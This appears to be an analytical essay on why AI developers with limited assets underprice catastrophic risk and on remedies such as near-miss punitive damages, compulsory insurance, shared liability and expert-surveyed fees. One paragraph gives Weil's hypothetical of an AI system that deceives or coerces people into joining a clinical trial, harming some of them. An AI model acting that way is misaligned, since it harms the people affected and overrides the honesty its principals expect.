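The 58 percent also depends on the developers' errors being independent. AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their mistakes are probably correlated. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken release would fall back to 16 percent, but a majority vote would no longer help. Self-interest makes a mistaken release more likely, because a developer that counted its own $10 billion gain a second time would release a model that it believed would cost society up to $10 billion. In the example, each developer's chance of releasing the model would rise from 16 to 31 percent, and the chance that at least one of the five released it would rise from 58 to 84 percent.

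## Why a firm ignores harm it could never pay for

In the worked example, the firm could pay for only 2 percent of the harm from a catastrophe. If it cares only about its owners' money, it has no reason to count the rest.

### How limited assets weaken care

The standard model of this problem comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. He considers an injurer, meaning a person or firm that might cause an accident and can make one less likely by taking care. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *H* the harm. Society wants the level of care that minimizes

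*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*.

An injurer with assets *A* can't pay more than *A*. If the law makes it pay for every accident it causes, it minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*),

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, use this compact form of the model.

Each additional dollar spent on care reduces the risk by less than the one before. For society, spending should stop when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm, but the injurer stops sooner, when the last dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar. If its assets are a fiftieth of the harm, as in the example, another dollar of care at that point would still prevent about $50 of expected harm. Shavell shows that an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and that above that level, care rises with assets.

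Limited assets also lead firms to take up dangerous activities too often. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company may build the plant anyway because it can lose only its $100 million.

### The private price in the example

The firm in the example can lose $200 billion, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe has a private price of $0.2 billion. The social price is $10 billion. The firm gains $10 billion from release, so it would release the model at any risk below

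$10 billion ÷ $200 billion = 5 percent.

The social limit is 0.3 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the expected harm would be $500 billion.

Every plausible estimate of the risk, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, is below 5 percent, so the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the firm's decision. What society should want, however, depends on which estimate is right. The firm also has no financial reason to pay for research to settle the question. The perfect test that justified a $3 billion delay for society is worth nothing to the firm, because the firm would release even a model it knew to be the dangerous type.

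Now suppose the firm can buy safeguards in rounds, and each round costs $2 billion and halves the remaining risk. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

| Rounds of safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.25 | 7.25 | 6.025 |

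Society's cost is lowest with two rounds, while the firm's cost is lowest with none. If the risk were 1 in 100, society's cost would be lowest with five rounds, but the firm still wouldn't buy the first because it would save the firm only $1 billion.

These figures apply only if a court would always hold the firm liable. If victims had an even chance of winning, the private price would fall to $0.1 billion.

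The firm also ignores the $20 billion of benefits to users, which by itself would make it too cautious. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would release the model only if the risk were below 0.1 percent, a stricter limit than society's. In the example, it counts a third of the benefits but only a fiftieth of the harm.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that limited assets reduce care less under negligence, because a firm that meets the standard avoids liability completely, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes liability less likely.

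Suppose a court in the example applies a negligence rule that requires the two rounds of safeguards society wants, which cost $4 billion. A firm that ignores the requirement expects to lose 1 in 1,000 of its assets, so complying is cheaper only if its assets exceed $4 trillion. The option of buying just one round doesn't change that threshold. Under strict liability, a firm would buy the first round only if it had at least $4 trillion, and the second only if it had at least $8 trillion. Negligence therefore gives better results for firms with between $4 trillion and $8 trillion, but a firm with $200 billion buys no safeguards under either rule.

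Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken the required care pays nothing for the $2.5 billion of expected harm that remains, even if it is rich enough to pay for any harm it causes. Suppose a release is worth $5 billion to the firm and nothing to anyone else. The firm spends $4 billion on safeguards and comes out $1 billion ahead, but society as a whole loses $1.5 billion. Courts must also decide how much care was enough, which is difficult when developers themselves disagree.

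### Why the firm wouldn't want full insurance

Insurers won't sell the firm $10 trillion of cover, and the firm wouldn't buy it if they did. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never otherwise bear. For the firm in our example, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion, and $9.8 billion of that would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

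A firm that cares only about its average profit would buy no cover. Owners who dislike risk might buy some, but only if they had enough to lose. For instance, if their utility rises with the square root of their wealth, full cover is worth buying only when they have more than about $5 trillion at stake.

In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful it is and set the premium accordingly. An insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but may not know how well the company trains its operators, in which case insurance could make the company less careful. An AI insurer would have the same trouble judging how seriously a developer's staff investigate warning signs.

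### Shareholders' option to walk away

The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes pointed out in 1973 that shares in a company with debts resemble a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price. If the company has assets *A* and owes *L*, its shareholders get

max(*A* − *L*, 0).

Shareholders keep whatever is left after the company pays its debts. If the debts exceed the assets, shareholders can walk away, because limited liability means they don't have to pay the company's debts themselves.

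In the example, the firm's right to walk away is worth $9.8 billion, one-thousandth of the $9.8 trillion it couldn't pay. This equals the gap between the social price and the private price. The firm gets this protection from the possible victims, who receive nothing for it.

Options are worth more when the possible outcomes are more spread out, so limited liability makes tail risks especially attractive to a firm. Compare the example's release with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. Both have a social price of $10 billion. The alternative's private price is also $10 billion, because the firm could pay for all the harm, but the example's private price is only $0.2 billion. A firm choosing between two such designs would therefore prefer the one with the rarer, catastrophic harm.

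The incentive to take care also weakens when a firm is in financial trouble. If a bad year reduced the firm's value to $20 billion, the private price of the same catastrophe would fall to $20 million, just when the firm had the most to gain from a risky release.

### Putting assets out of reach

A firm can also choose how much its owners have at stake. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2008), the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier study an entrepreneur who uses secured debt to shield assets from accident victims. In a bankruptcy, secured lenders have first claim on the assets pledged to them, so victims get only what is left.

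Suppose the firm in the example borrows $150 billion against its assets and pays the money to its shareholders. If a catastrophe bankrupts the firm, the lenders take $150 billion and the shareholders lose only the remaining $50 billion. The private price falls to $0.05 billion, and the firm would accept a risk of up to 20 percent. If the assets keep their value, the lenders are repaid in full, so they have little reason to insist on safeguards.

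Che and Spier find that the entrepreneur borrows more than is good for society. For a fixed amount of borrowing, though, secured debt gives the entrepreneur a better incentive to take care than unsecured debt or selling shares to outsiders. Secured lenders recover more after an accident and so charge less interest, which leaves the entrepreneur with more to lose. Banning secured debt therefore wouldn't necessarily make a firm more careful.

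Releasing the model through a subsidiary can have a similar effect. If the subsidiary had $5 billion in assets, and courts didn't make the parent company pay, the private price would be $5 million. Courts sometimes hold a parent liable, but usually only when it has abused the arrangement.

Owners may also expect the government to rescue the company. Trout calls this "charity hazard" and lists it among the distortions that can make firms less careful. In the example, an even chance of a rescue that preserved the shares' full value would halve the private price to $0.1 billion and double the acceptable risk to 10 percent. A rescue that wiped out the shareholders but repaid the lenders would not change the shareholders' incentive, but it would still encourage lenders to finance risky firms cheaply.

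### When limited assets make a firm more careful

In Shavell's model, care is effort, such as paying attention while driving, which doesn't use up the money available for damages. Safeguards for an AI model cost money, which leaves less for damages. In 1990, the economist T. Randolph Beard showed that when care costs money, a firm with limited assets can take too much care instead of too little.

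Miceli and Segerson explain that if an accident is going to take everything the firm has left, the victims lose whatever the firm has already spent on care. Care therefore costs the firm less than its full price, with a discount equal to the probability of an accident.

Suppose a firm with $90 million faces a 50 percent chance of causing $100 million in harm. A safeguard that costs $21 million would lower the chance to 30 percent, preventing $20 million of expected harm. Without the safeguard, the firm expects to lose $45 million. With it, the firm pays $21 million and has a 30 percent chance of losing its remaining $69 million, for an expected total of $41.7 million. The firm therefore buys the safeguard, even though it costs $1 million more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

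The discount is large here only because an accident is so likely. In the release example, the first $2 billion round of safeguards would seem about $1 million cheaper to the firm, far too little to change its decision. Beard's result is correct, but it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest narrow the exception further by showing that a firm can take too much care when care makes an accident less likely, but never when care only makes the accident smaller. Some AI safeguards, such as rapid detection of misuse, mainly limit the damage. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, a safeguard that halves the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion is worth $5 billion to society. It is worth nothing to the firm, which would lose its $200 billion either way. The firm gains only if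 the safeguard reduces the harm below $200 billion, a cut of more than 98 percent.

Owners who dislike risk may also take more care, because they give ruin more weight than its expected cost. But if their utility rises with the square root of wealth, they would still pay only about $0.2 billion for the first round of safeguards, a tenth of its cost. Shareholders who spread their money over many companies have even less reason to worry about losing one of them.

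### Can today's developers pay?

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. In 2025, Trout asked whether the main developers could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most insurers could cover. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. Most of their value was in software and reputation, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in staff, who could leave.

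Trout was less sure about the larger startups. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money if their investors didn't panic. xAI looked financially safer because Elon Musk's fortune was behind it.

Anthropic could now pay easily. Its filing for its first public share sale showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger reserves at the end of June. The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), compared with the $60 billion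 in Trout's figures.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, raised $75 billion in June. The leading startups therefore probably now pass Trout's $20 billion test, although many smaller developers would still fail it.

A $10 trillion catastrophe is 500 times larger, and Anthropic's $122 billion would cover 1.2 percent of it. But the owners could lose much more than the cash, because the share price includes the future profits investors expect. The table shows how the worked example changes with the owners' maximum loss.

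| Most the owners can lose | Private price | Highest risk at which the firm releases without safeguards | Rounds of safeguards it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $0.006 billion | Any | 0 |
| $200 billion | $0.2 billion | 5% | 0 |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | 0.67% | 0 |
| $3 trillion | $3 billion | 0.33% | 0 |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | 0.1% | 2 |

The first row uses Trout's 2025 valuation of Mistral, and the third uses Anthropic's value at its share sale. At $1.5 trillion, the firm would no longer release an unprotected model with a 1 in 100 risk. At $3 trillion, the highest risk at which it would release a model is close to society's limit of 0.3 percent, but only because it ignores about two-thirds of both the benefits and the harm. It still buys no safeguards when the risk is 1 in 1,000. Rising share prices have thus given the leading developers better incentives for deciding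 whether to release a model than for deciding how safe to make it.

A high share price doesn't guarantee that a developer could compensate victims. A catastrophe would probably destroy much of its market value, and other creditors would compete with victims for what remained. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic contracts for computing power, 70 percent of which the company can't cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has also made uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

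A developer can hold more cash than the harm it causes and still leave most of its victims' losses unpaid. Suppose Anthropic failed after causing $100 billion in harm, with only its $122 billion in cash left. If its suppliers claimed the full $441 billion of contracts it can't cancel, and all claims ranked equally, the victims would recover about $23 billion. The suppliers could rent the computing power to someone else, so they would probably claim less, leaving more for the victims.

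Trout concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the most important distortion in the industry. He objects that Shavell's model leaves out future profits, the privileges a company loses in bankruptcy, and everything its leaders value besides money. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share matters at least as much.

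Using a company's market value instead of its current assets answers most of the objection about future profits. Trout is probably right about losses of $20 billion, but judgment-proofness can still matter for losses 500 times as large. Competition between developers also makes the problem worse. Anthropic warned investors that delaying or restricting a release for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The firm bears that harm itself, while most of the benefit of caution goes to other people.

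The objection about motives other than money is stronger. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors may therefore consider harm that the company could never pay for. But under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, not the people at risk from a release.

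### When no court remains

Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue the firm or judge the claim. The owners would lose their investment, as they would in any catastrophe that bankrupted the firm, so the private price of a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction stays at $0.2 billion in the example. The social price, at the US value of a statistical life, is $114 trillion. The firm would still accept any risk below 5 percent, which is about 190,000 times the 1 in 3.8 million probability at which release breaks even for society.

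Trout argues that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. Better security for model weights might well reduce both. But a firm that feared only lawsuits would have no reason to buy a safeguard that worked solely against extinction. Any charge for that risk would have to come before the catastrophe, as it does under some of the remedies in the next section.

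### Wouldn't the owners die too?

A developer's owners and staff have reason to fear extinction even if no court could hold them liable, since it would kill them and their families too. But each of them has only one life to lose, and together they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

Suppose the firm's leaders, staff and their families number 10,000. At $14.2 million per life, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death costs each of them $14,200, or $142 million in total, which is less than 2 percent of the firm's $10 billion gain. A founder who received 1 percent of the gain would get $100 million for accepting the same risk. Rich people would pay more than average to stay alive, but this founder would have to value their own life at $100 billion to refuse.

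The objection is stronger for small shareholders. A $10 billion gain raises the value of a $200 billion company by 5 percent, so someone with $10,000 of its shares makes $500 from the release and bears the same $14,200 risk. Anyone with less than $284,000 invested would be better off if the firm held the model back.

But small shareholders rarely control the decision. At Anthropic, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust can elect a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would share the danger but not the profit. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

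Fear of death also does little to prevent catastrophes that most people would survive. If the harm in the example is 700,000 deaths spread evenly over the world, avoiding the risk is worth only $1.25 to each employee.

Concern for other people could be a much stronger motive. If the firm's leaders valued each stranger's life at one ten-thousandth of the usual $14.2 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would count as a loss of about $11 billion, which would outweigh the firm's gain. The same value per life would add only $1 million to the price of a 1 in 1,000 chance of the 700,000 deaths.

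A developer's leaders can take the risk of their own deaths seriously and still decide to release a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which builds advanced AI, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. That estimate covers AI as a whole, and someone who holds it may believe that a careful company lowers the danger or that the benefits justify it.

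## Ways to charge developers for uninsurable harm

Releasing the model in the worked example creates $10 billion of expected harm, and the firm expects to pay only $0.2 billion of it. A charge of $9.8 billion for the rest would raise the private price to the social price. The firm would have to pay this charge in advance, whether or not a catastrophe ever happened, because after one there would be too little left to collect.

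### What a full charge would do

The charge and the firm's own expected loss would together take all of the $10 billion the firm gains from release, even though society would still gain $20 billion. The table shows the figures for other levels of risk, in billions of dollars, if the firm adds no safeguards.

| Chance of catastrophe | Society's net gain | Firm's profit with no charge | Firm's profit with a full charge |
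|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 29 | 9.98 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 9.6 | −10 |
| 1 in 100 | −70 | 8 | −90 |

The charge stops the release with a 1 in 100 risk, as it should, but it also stops the one with a 1 in 500 risk, which would do more good than harm. It blocks every release with a risk between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, because the firm pays for all of the harm and receives only a third of the benefits.

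A government could correct this by paying the firm for the $20 billion of benefits to users. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the government would pay the firm about $10 billion more than it collected, which voters would probably not accept for a product that might kill 700,000 people. Users' benefits are also hard to measure, and the firm would have a reason to exaggerate them. Paying only for benefits that outsiders can count, such as a new vaccine, would be more realistic.

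If the firm were charged for a third of the harm, it would also release at the right levels of risk, but it would buy too few safeguards. The first round of safeguards costs $2 billion and halves the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. It would save the firm only $1.7 billion, so the firm would not buy it. Under the full charge, the firm buys two rounds, pays a total of $6.5 billion for safeguards and remaining harm, and keeps $3.5 billion.

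Safeguards also make the release worthwhile for the firm at 1 in 500, since three rounds would leave it with $1.5 billion. Overcharging therefore matters most when safeguards are expensive or don't exist. At 1 in 100, even the best number of rounds leaves a total cost of about $13 billion, so the firm would abandon a release worth $17 billion to society.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers through the courts. When an AI system causes a small accident that might have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, on top of compensation for the actual harm.

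Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't recruit enough patients honestly, and deceives or coerces people into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The incident shows that the system pursues its goals by unacceptable means, and its developer was lucky to learn this from such limited harm. If releasing the system had carried a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction, the developer should pay a total of one millionth of the cost of human extinction, divided among the victims of such accidents. That total is $114 billion at the US value of a statistical life.

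In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate.
- *CP* is the victim's own loss, and *CT* is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause.
- *EP* measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut it by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2.
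- *EA* is the average of that measure over all the compensable harms.

Suppose the release in the worked example has a 10 percent chance of causing a revealing accident with $1 billion of damage. *N* is $9.8 billion and *CT* is $100 million, a ratio of 98. If the injuries are all equally revealing, a victim who lost $1 million receives $98 million in punitive damages, and all the victims together receive $98 billion. The firm has a 10 percent chance of paying that, so its expected payment is $9.8 billion, which equals the missing charge.

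*CT* has to be the harm the developer should have expected, not the harm that happened. Weil suggests that courts could instead estimate the harm the system actually did. But if the jury in the example used that $1 billion, the victims would receive $9.8 billion in total, and the firm's expected payment would be a tenth of what it should be.

Developers might prevent the small accidents and leave the catastrophic risk alone, but the formula partly deals with this. If a firm halves the chance of the accident without changing the catastrophic risk, *CT* halves and each victim's award doubles, so the firm's expected punitive damages stay the same. Weil notes that a firm could still avoid punitive damages by eliminating compensable harm altogether, because nobody would then have a claim.

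The firm's limited assets create a larger loophole. If the firm reduced the chance of a near miss to 1 percent, the formula would require $980 billion in punitive damages, but the firm has only $200 billion. Its expected payment would fall from $9.8 billion to about $2 billion, though the catastrophe would be as likely as before. In this example, the firm can pay the full amount only if the chance of a near miss is at least about 5 percent. Weil accepts that the scheme wouldn't work very well if developers expect near misses to be rare.

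Courts would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether the system is capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it. The total would be a lower bound, since the list would be incomplete. The estimate should reflect what a reasonable developer could have known at the time and should not use the accident itself as evidence.

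In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that courts' estimates would vary wildly and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safeguards. He also thinks such awards may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 98 times the compensation, so due process may be the most serious obstacle.

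Near-miss damages also don't account for the harm that follows when a release leads rivals to speed up. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil says courts couldn't feasibly hold the developer responsible for that harm.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to show that they can pay. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways to do this. A minimum asset requirement keeps out the poorest firms, which would take the least care. But it also excludes some firms whose activities would do more good than harm, and it doesn't make the firms that qualify any more careful. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm.

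No AI developer could meet a requirement of $10 trillion. A requirement of $3 trillion would improve the release decision in the example but not the safeguards, and it would still leave the market to a few giant companies.

Compulsory insurance makes firms pay in advance through their premiums. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can see how much care a customer takes, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves the customer $500, compared with $100 without insurance.

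The case for compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. If they can't, compulsory cover makes developers less careful, partly because paying the premium leaves them with less money to lose. A minimum asset requirement may then work better.

Weil (2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*) thinks insurers would oversee AI developers better than auditors would. Several US proposals would have developers choose and pay a licensed private verifier, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A lenient verifier would win more business, whereas an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay claims.

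But Weil concedes that premiums wouldn't reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer can't lose more than its capital, so it is judgment-proof too. Trout thinks a developer could buy at most $20 billion of coverage. In the example, an actuarially fair premium for that coverage would be only $20 million, about 0.2 percent of the missing charge. Weil would add public oversight of these risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones. Like Trout, he expects precautions against ordinary losses to reduce catastrophic risk too, but that is less plausible when a user spends months designing a pathogen without causing any smaller loss.

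Trout warns against a mandate that requires many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of general cover with the usual exclusions, because insurers would exclude catastrophes. He would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, of at least about $2 billion each, against named catastrophes that the insurer may not exclude. He would also bar them from using captives, which are insurance companies they own.

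Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars. He expects few to offer much more than $500 million without government pressure. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. That is a hundred times the expected payout if the chance of a claim is 1 in 1,000, but only 2 percent of the missing charge. Most of the reduction in risk would therefore have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions rather than from the premium.

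Critics doubt that insurers can compare developers' technical risks. Trout replies that insurers can still base premiums on the scale of a company's operations and refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections, as cyber insurers do with firms that don't use multi-factor authentication. This could discourage developers from releasing too much, even if it did little to make each release safer.

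### An insurer owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Because its members' money would be at stake, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool safety research. Court cases, by contrast, usually end in a settlement that lawyers draft, without experts investigating what went wrong.

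All three have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout works for AIUC, which Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded, according to an earlier article by the same three, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

Their proposal has a working precedent in Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by US nuclear operators that insures the cost of cleaning up their sites. A mutual can return its surplus to its members. It also keeps more of the benefit from safety research, because a competing insurer can't use the results to win its customers. Trout suggests that AI companies could lend engineers to their mutual, which would give it expertise that ordinary insurers lack.

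However, a mutual could also protect its members from higher standards. Courts applying a negligence rule often judge a company by what its industry normally does, so an insurer covering the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping normal practice lax. Trout proposes strict liability, under which following lax industry practice is no defense. He would also have the government threaten that, if developers don't form a mutual, it will make commercial insurers cover them jointly at a higher price.

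Even a well-run mutual insurer adds little money, because most of its capital comes from the developers it insures. It would do more to help them monitor each other than to pay victims.

### Making developers pay for each other's catastrophes

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, all other frontier developers would pay the remainder, each in proportion to its own risk. A formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue would estimate that risk. US states use a similar system to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails.

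Friedman expects developers to respond to shared liability by inspecting each other, agreeing on safety practices and sharing tools that keep models under control. A company that develops such a tool now gets little of the benefit, because rivals can copy it. Under shared liability, it would gain whenever a rival used the tool.

Suppose five developers, each worth $200 billion, share liability in the worked example, so together they could pay $1 trillion. The firm releasing the model still expects to lose $0.2 billion, so its incentive doesn't change. Its four rivals now expect to lose $0.8 billion between them, which gives them a reason to object. But a $2 billion safeguard that halves the risk would save the group only $0.5 billion, so they still wouldn't want to pay for it.

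The result is better if each developer is worth $1.5 trillion. The group's expected loss is then $7.5 billion, and the first safeguard reduces that loss by $3.75 billion. The releasing firm's share of the reduction is only $0.75 billion, so its rivals would have to pay for part of the safeguard or find a way to press the firm to install it. An AI catastrophe would probably also reduce the value of every AI company just when the group had to pay.

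The main objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its rivals paid for its mistakes. Friedman prefers to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own assets, so that it has as much to lose as before. He worries that this might destroy a company that was about to make an important safety discovery, so he also considers making rivals pay earlier, possibly as a loan to the responsible company.

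His formula would charge a careful company as much as a careless one of the same size, because computing power, model size and revenue don't fall when a developer adds safeguards. He doesn't address this weakness.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The US nuclear industry already combines compulsory insurance with shared liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities wouldn't build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how an accident's victims would get their money:

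1. The site's own insurance pays up to $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 covered reactors then pay up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
3. A surcharge of up to 5 percent on those payments brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress decides whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the act doesn't say where the money would come from.

Reactor owners pay over several years, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims of a large accident could wait a long time. In exchange for the limit on their total liability, owners accept all liability to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defenses. Insurance for an average site costs about $1.5 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers paid about $71 million in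 claims and legal costs for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no US nuclear accident has exhausted a site's own insurance.

Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry from insuring against its worst accidents. They point to Japan's Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors and has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the act guarantees victims compensation they might otherwise get later or not at all, at little cost to taxpayers.

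Both sides can be right, because the act's effect on victims depends on the operator's wealth. Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $90 billion in harm. If the operator has $5 billion, victims get over three times as much under the act as they could by taking everything it owns. If the operator has $50 billion, the limit protects money that victims could otherwise have claimed. The act therefore subsidizes rich operators more than poor ones.

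Leading AI developers have enough money to pay for harm above the same limit, so it would weaken their incentive to avoid that harm. If the firm in the example could lose only $16.3 billion, its private price would fall from $200 million to $16 million. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost. An AI version of the act would need a much higher limit, or a fee for the risk above it.

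The government charged nuclear operators a fee for its promise to pay, but set the fee at a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that an operator could reduce the fee only by building a smaller plant, so the fee did not affect how carefully operators ran their plants.

### A state fee based on expert surveys

Trout proposes a government program that every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join. The government would cover the catastrophes that private insurers won't and charge a fee for each training run based on its risk. He wrote this as an independent researcher with a grant from a nonprofit, before he joined AIUC.

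The government couldn't compensate anyone for extinction either, so a fee for that risk would be purely a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for harm it imposes on others. The fee is the only proposal here that would let the government charge the full $9.8 billion without waiting for an accident or finding an insurer with enough capital.

A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the probabilities. To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

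log(*x* / *y*),

where *x* is the share of experts who gave it and *y* is the average share they predicted, using a geometric mean. Experts also earn points for accurate predictions.

Suppose experts are asked whether a model of a given size has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If 40 percent answer yes, and the group predicted 25 percent yes and 75 percent no, each yes scores log(40/25), or 0.47, and each no scores log(60/75), or −0.22.

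The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects more people to answer yes than the group as a whole expects, and so expects yes to score well. The same reasoning leads an expert who believes the risk is low to answer no. Each does best by being honest, provided that most of the others are honest too. But because the method rewards honesty, not accuracy, it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

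Developers have a strong reason to lie, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. If 100 experts each put the risk in the worked example at 1 in 1,000, a developer that answered zero would reduce the average by 1 percent and save itself $98 million. Trout considers making the survey payments large enough to outweigh the gain from lying, but that would be very expensive. He instead proposes ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The developer would then have a reason to exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees, so most respondents should be independent experts. He would also fine collusion and reward people who report it.

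A fee charged when a developer trains a model would not affect the later decision to release it, because the developer would already have paid. A second fee at release could fix this, with a higher rate for published weights than for a hosted service.

Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. This repeats much of the mistake he finds in nuclear fees. In the worked example, two rounds of safeguards should reduce the fee from $9.8 billion to about $2.5 billion, but a fee based only on computing power wouldn't change. For the fee to reflect safeguards, the survey would have to ask about each model's, which would make it slower and require developers to share more information.

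The government would spend some of the revenue on safety research by adding to developers' own contributions, with more going to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. The formula favors research useful to the whole industry, though developers could exploit it by agreeing to fund each other's projects.

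### How insurers have priced past catastrophes

Each of these charges depends on someone's estimate of the risk, and insurers have sometimes estimated risk better than governments. Premiums for US nuclear plants implied that a reactor's core would suffer serious damage about once in 400 years of operation, according to a 1981 study that Trout cites. The estimate in the leading government report of the time was once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

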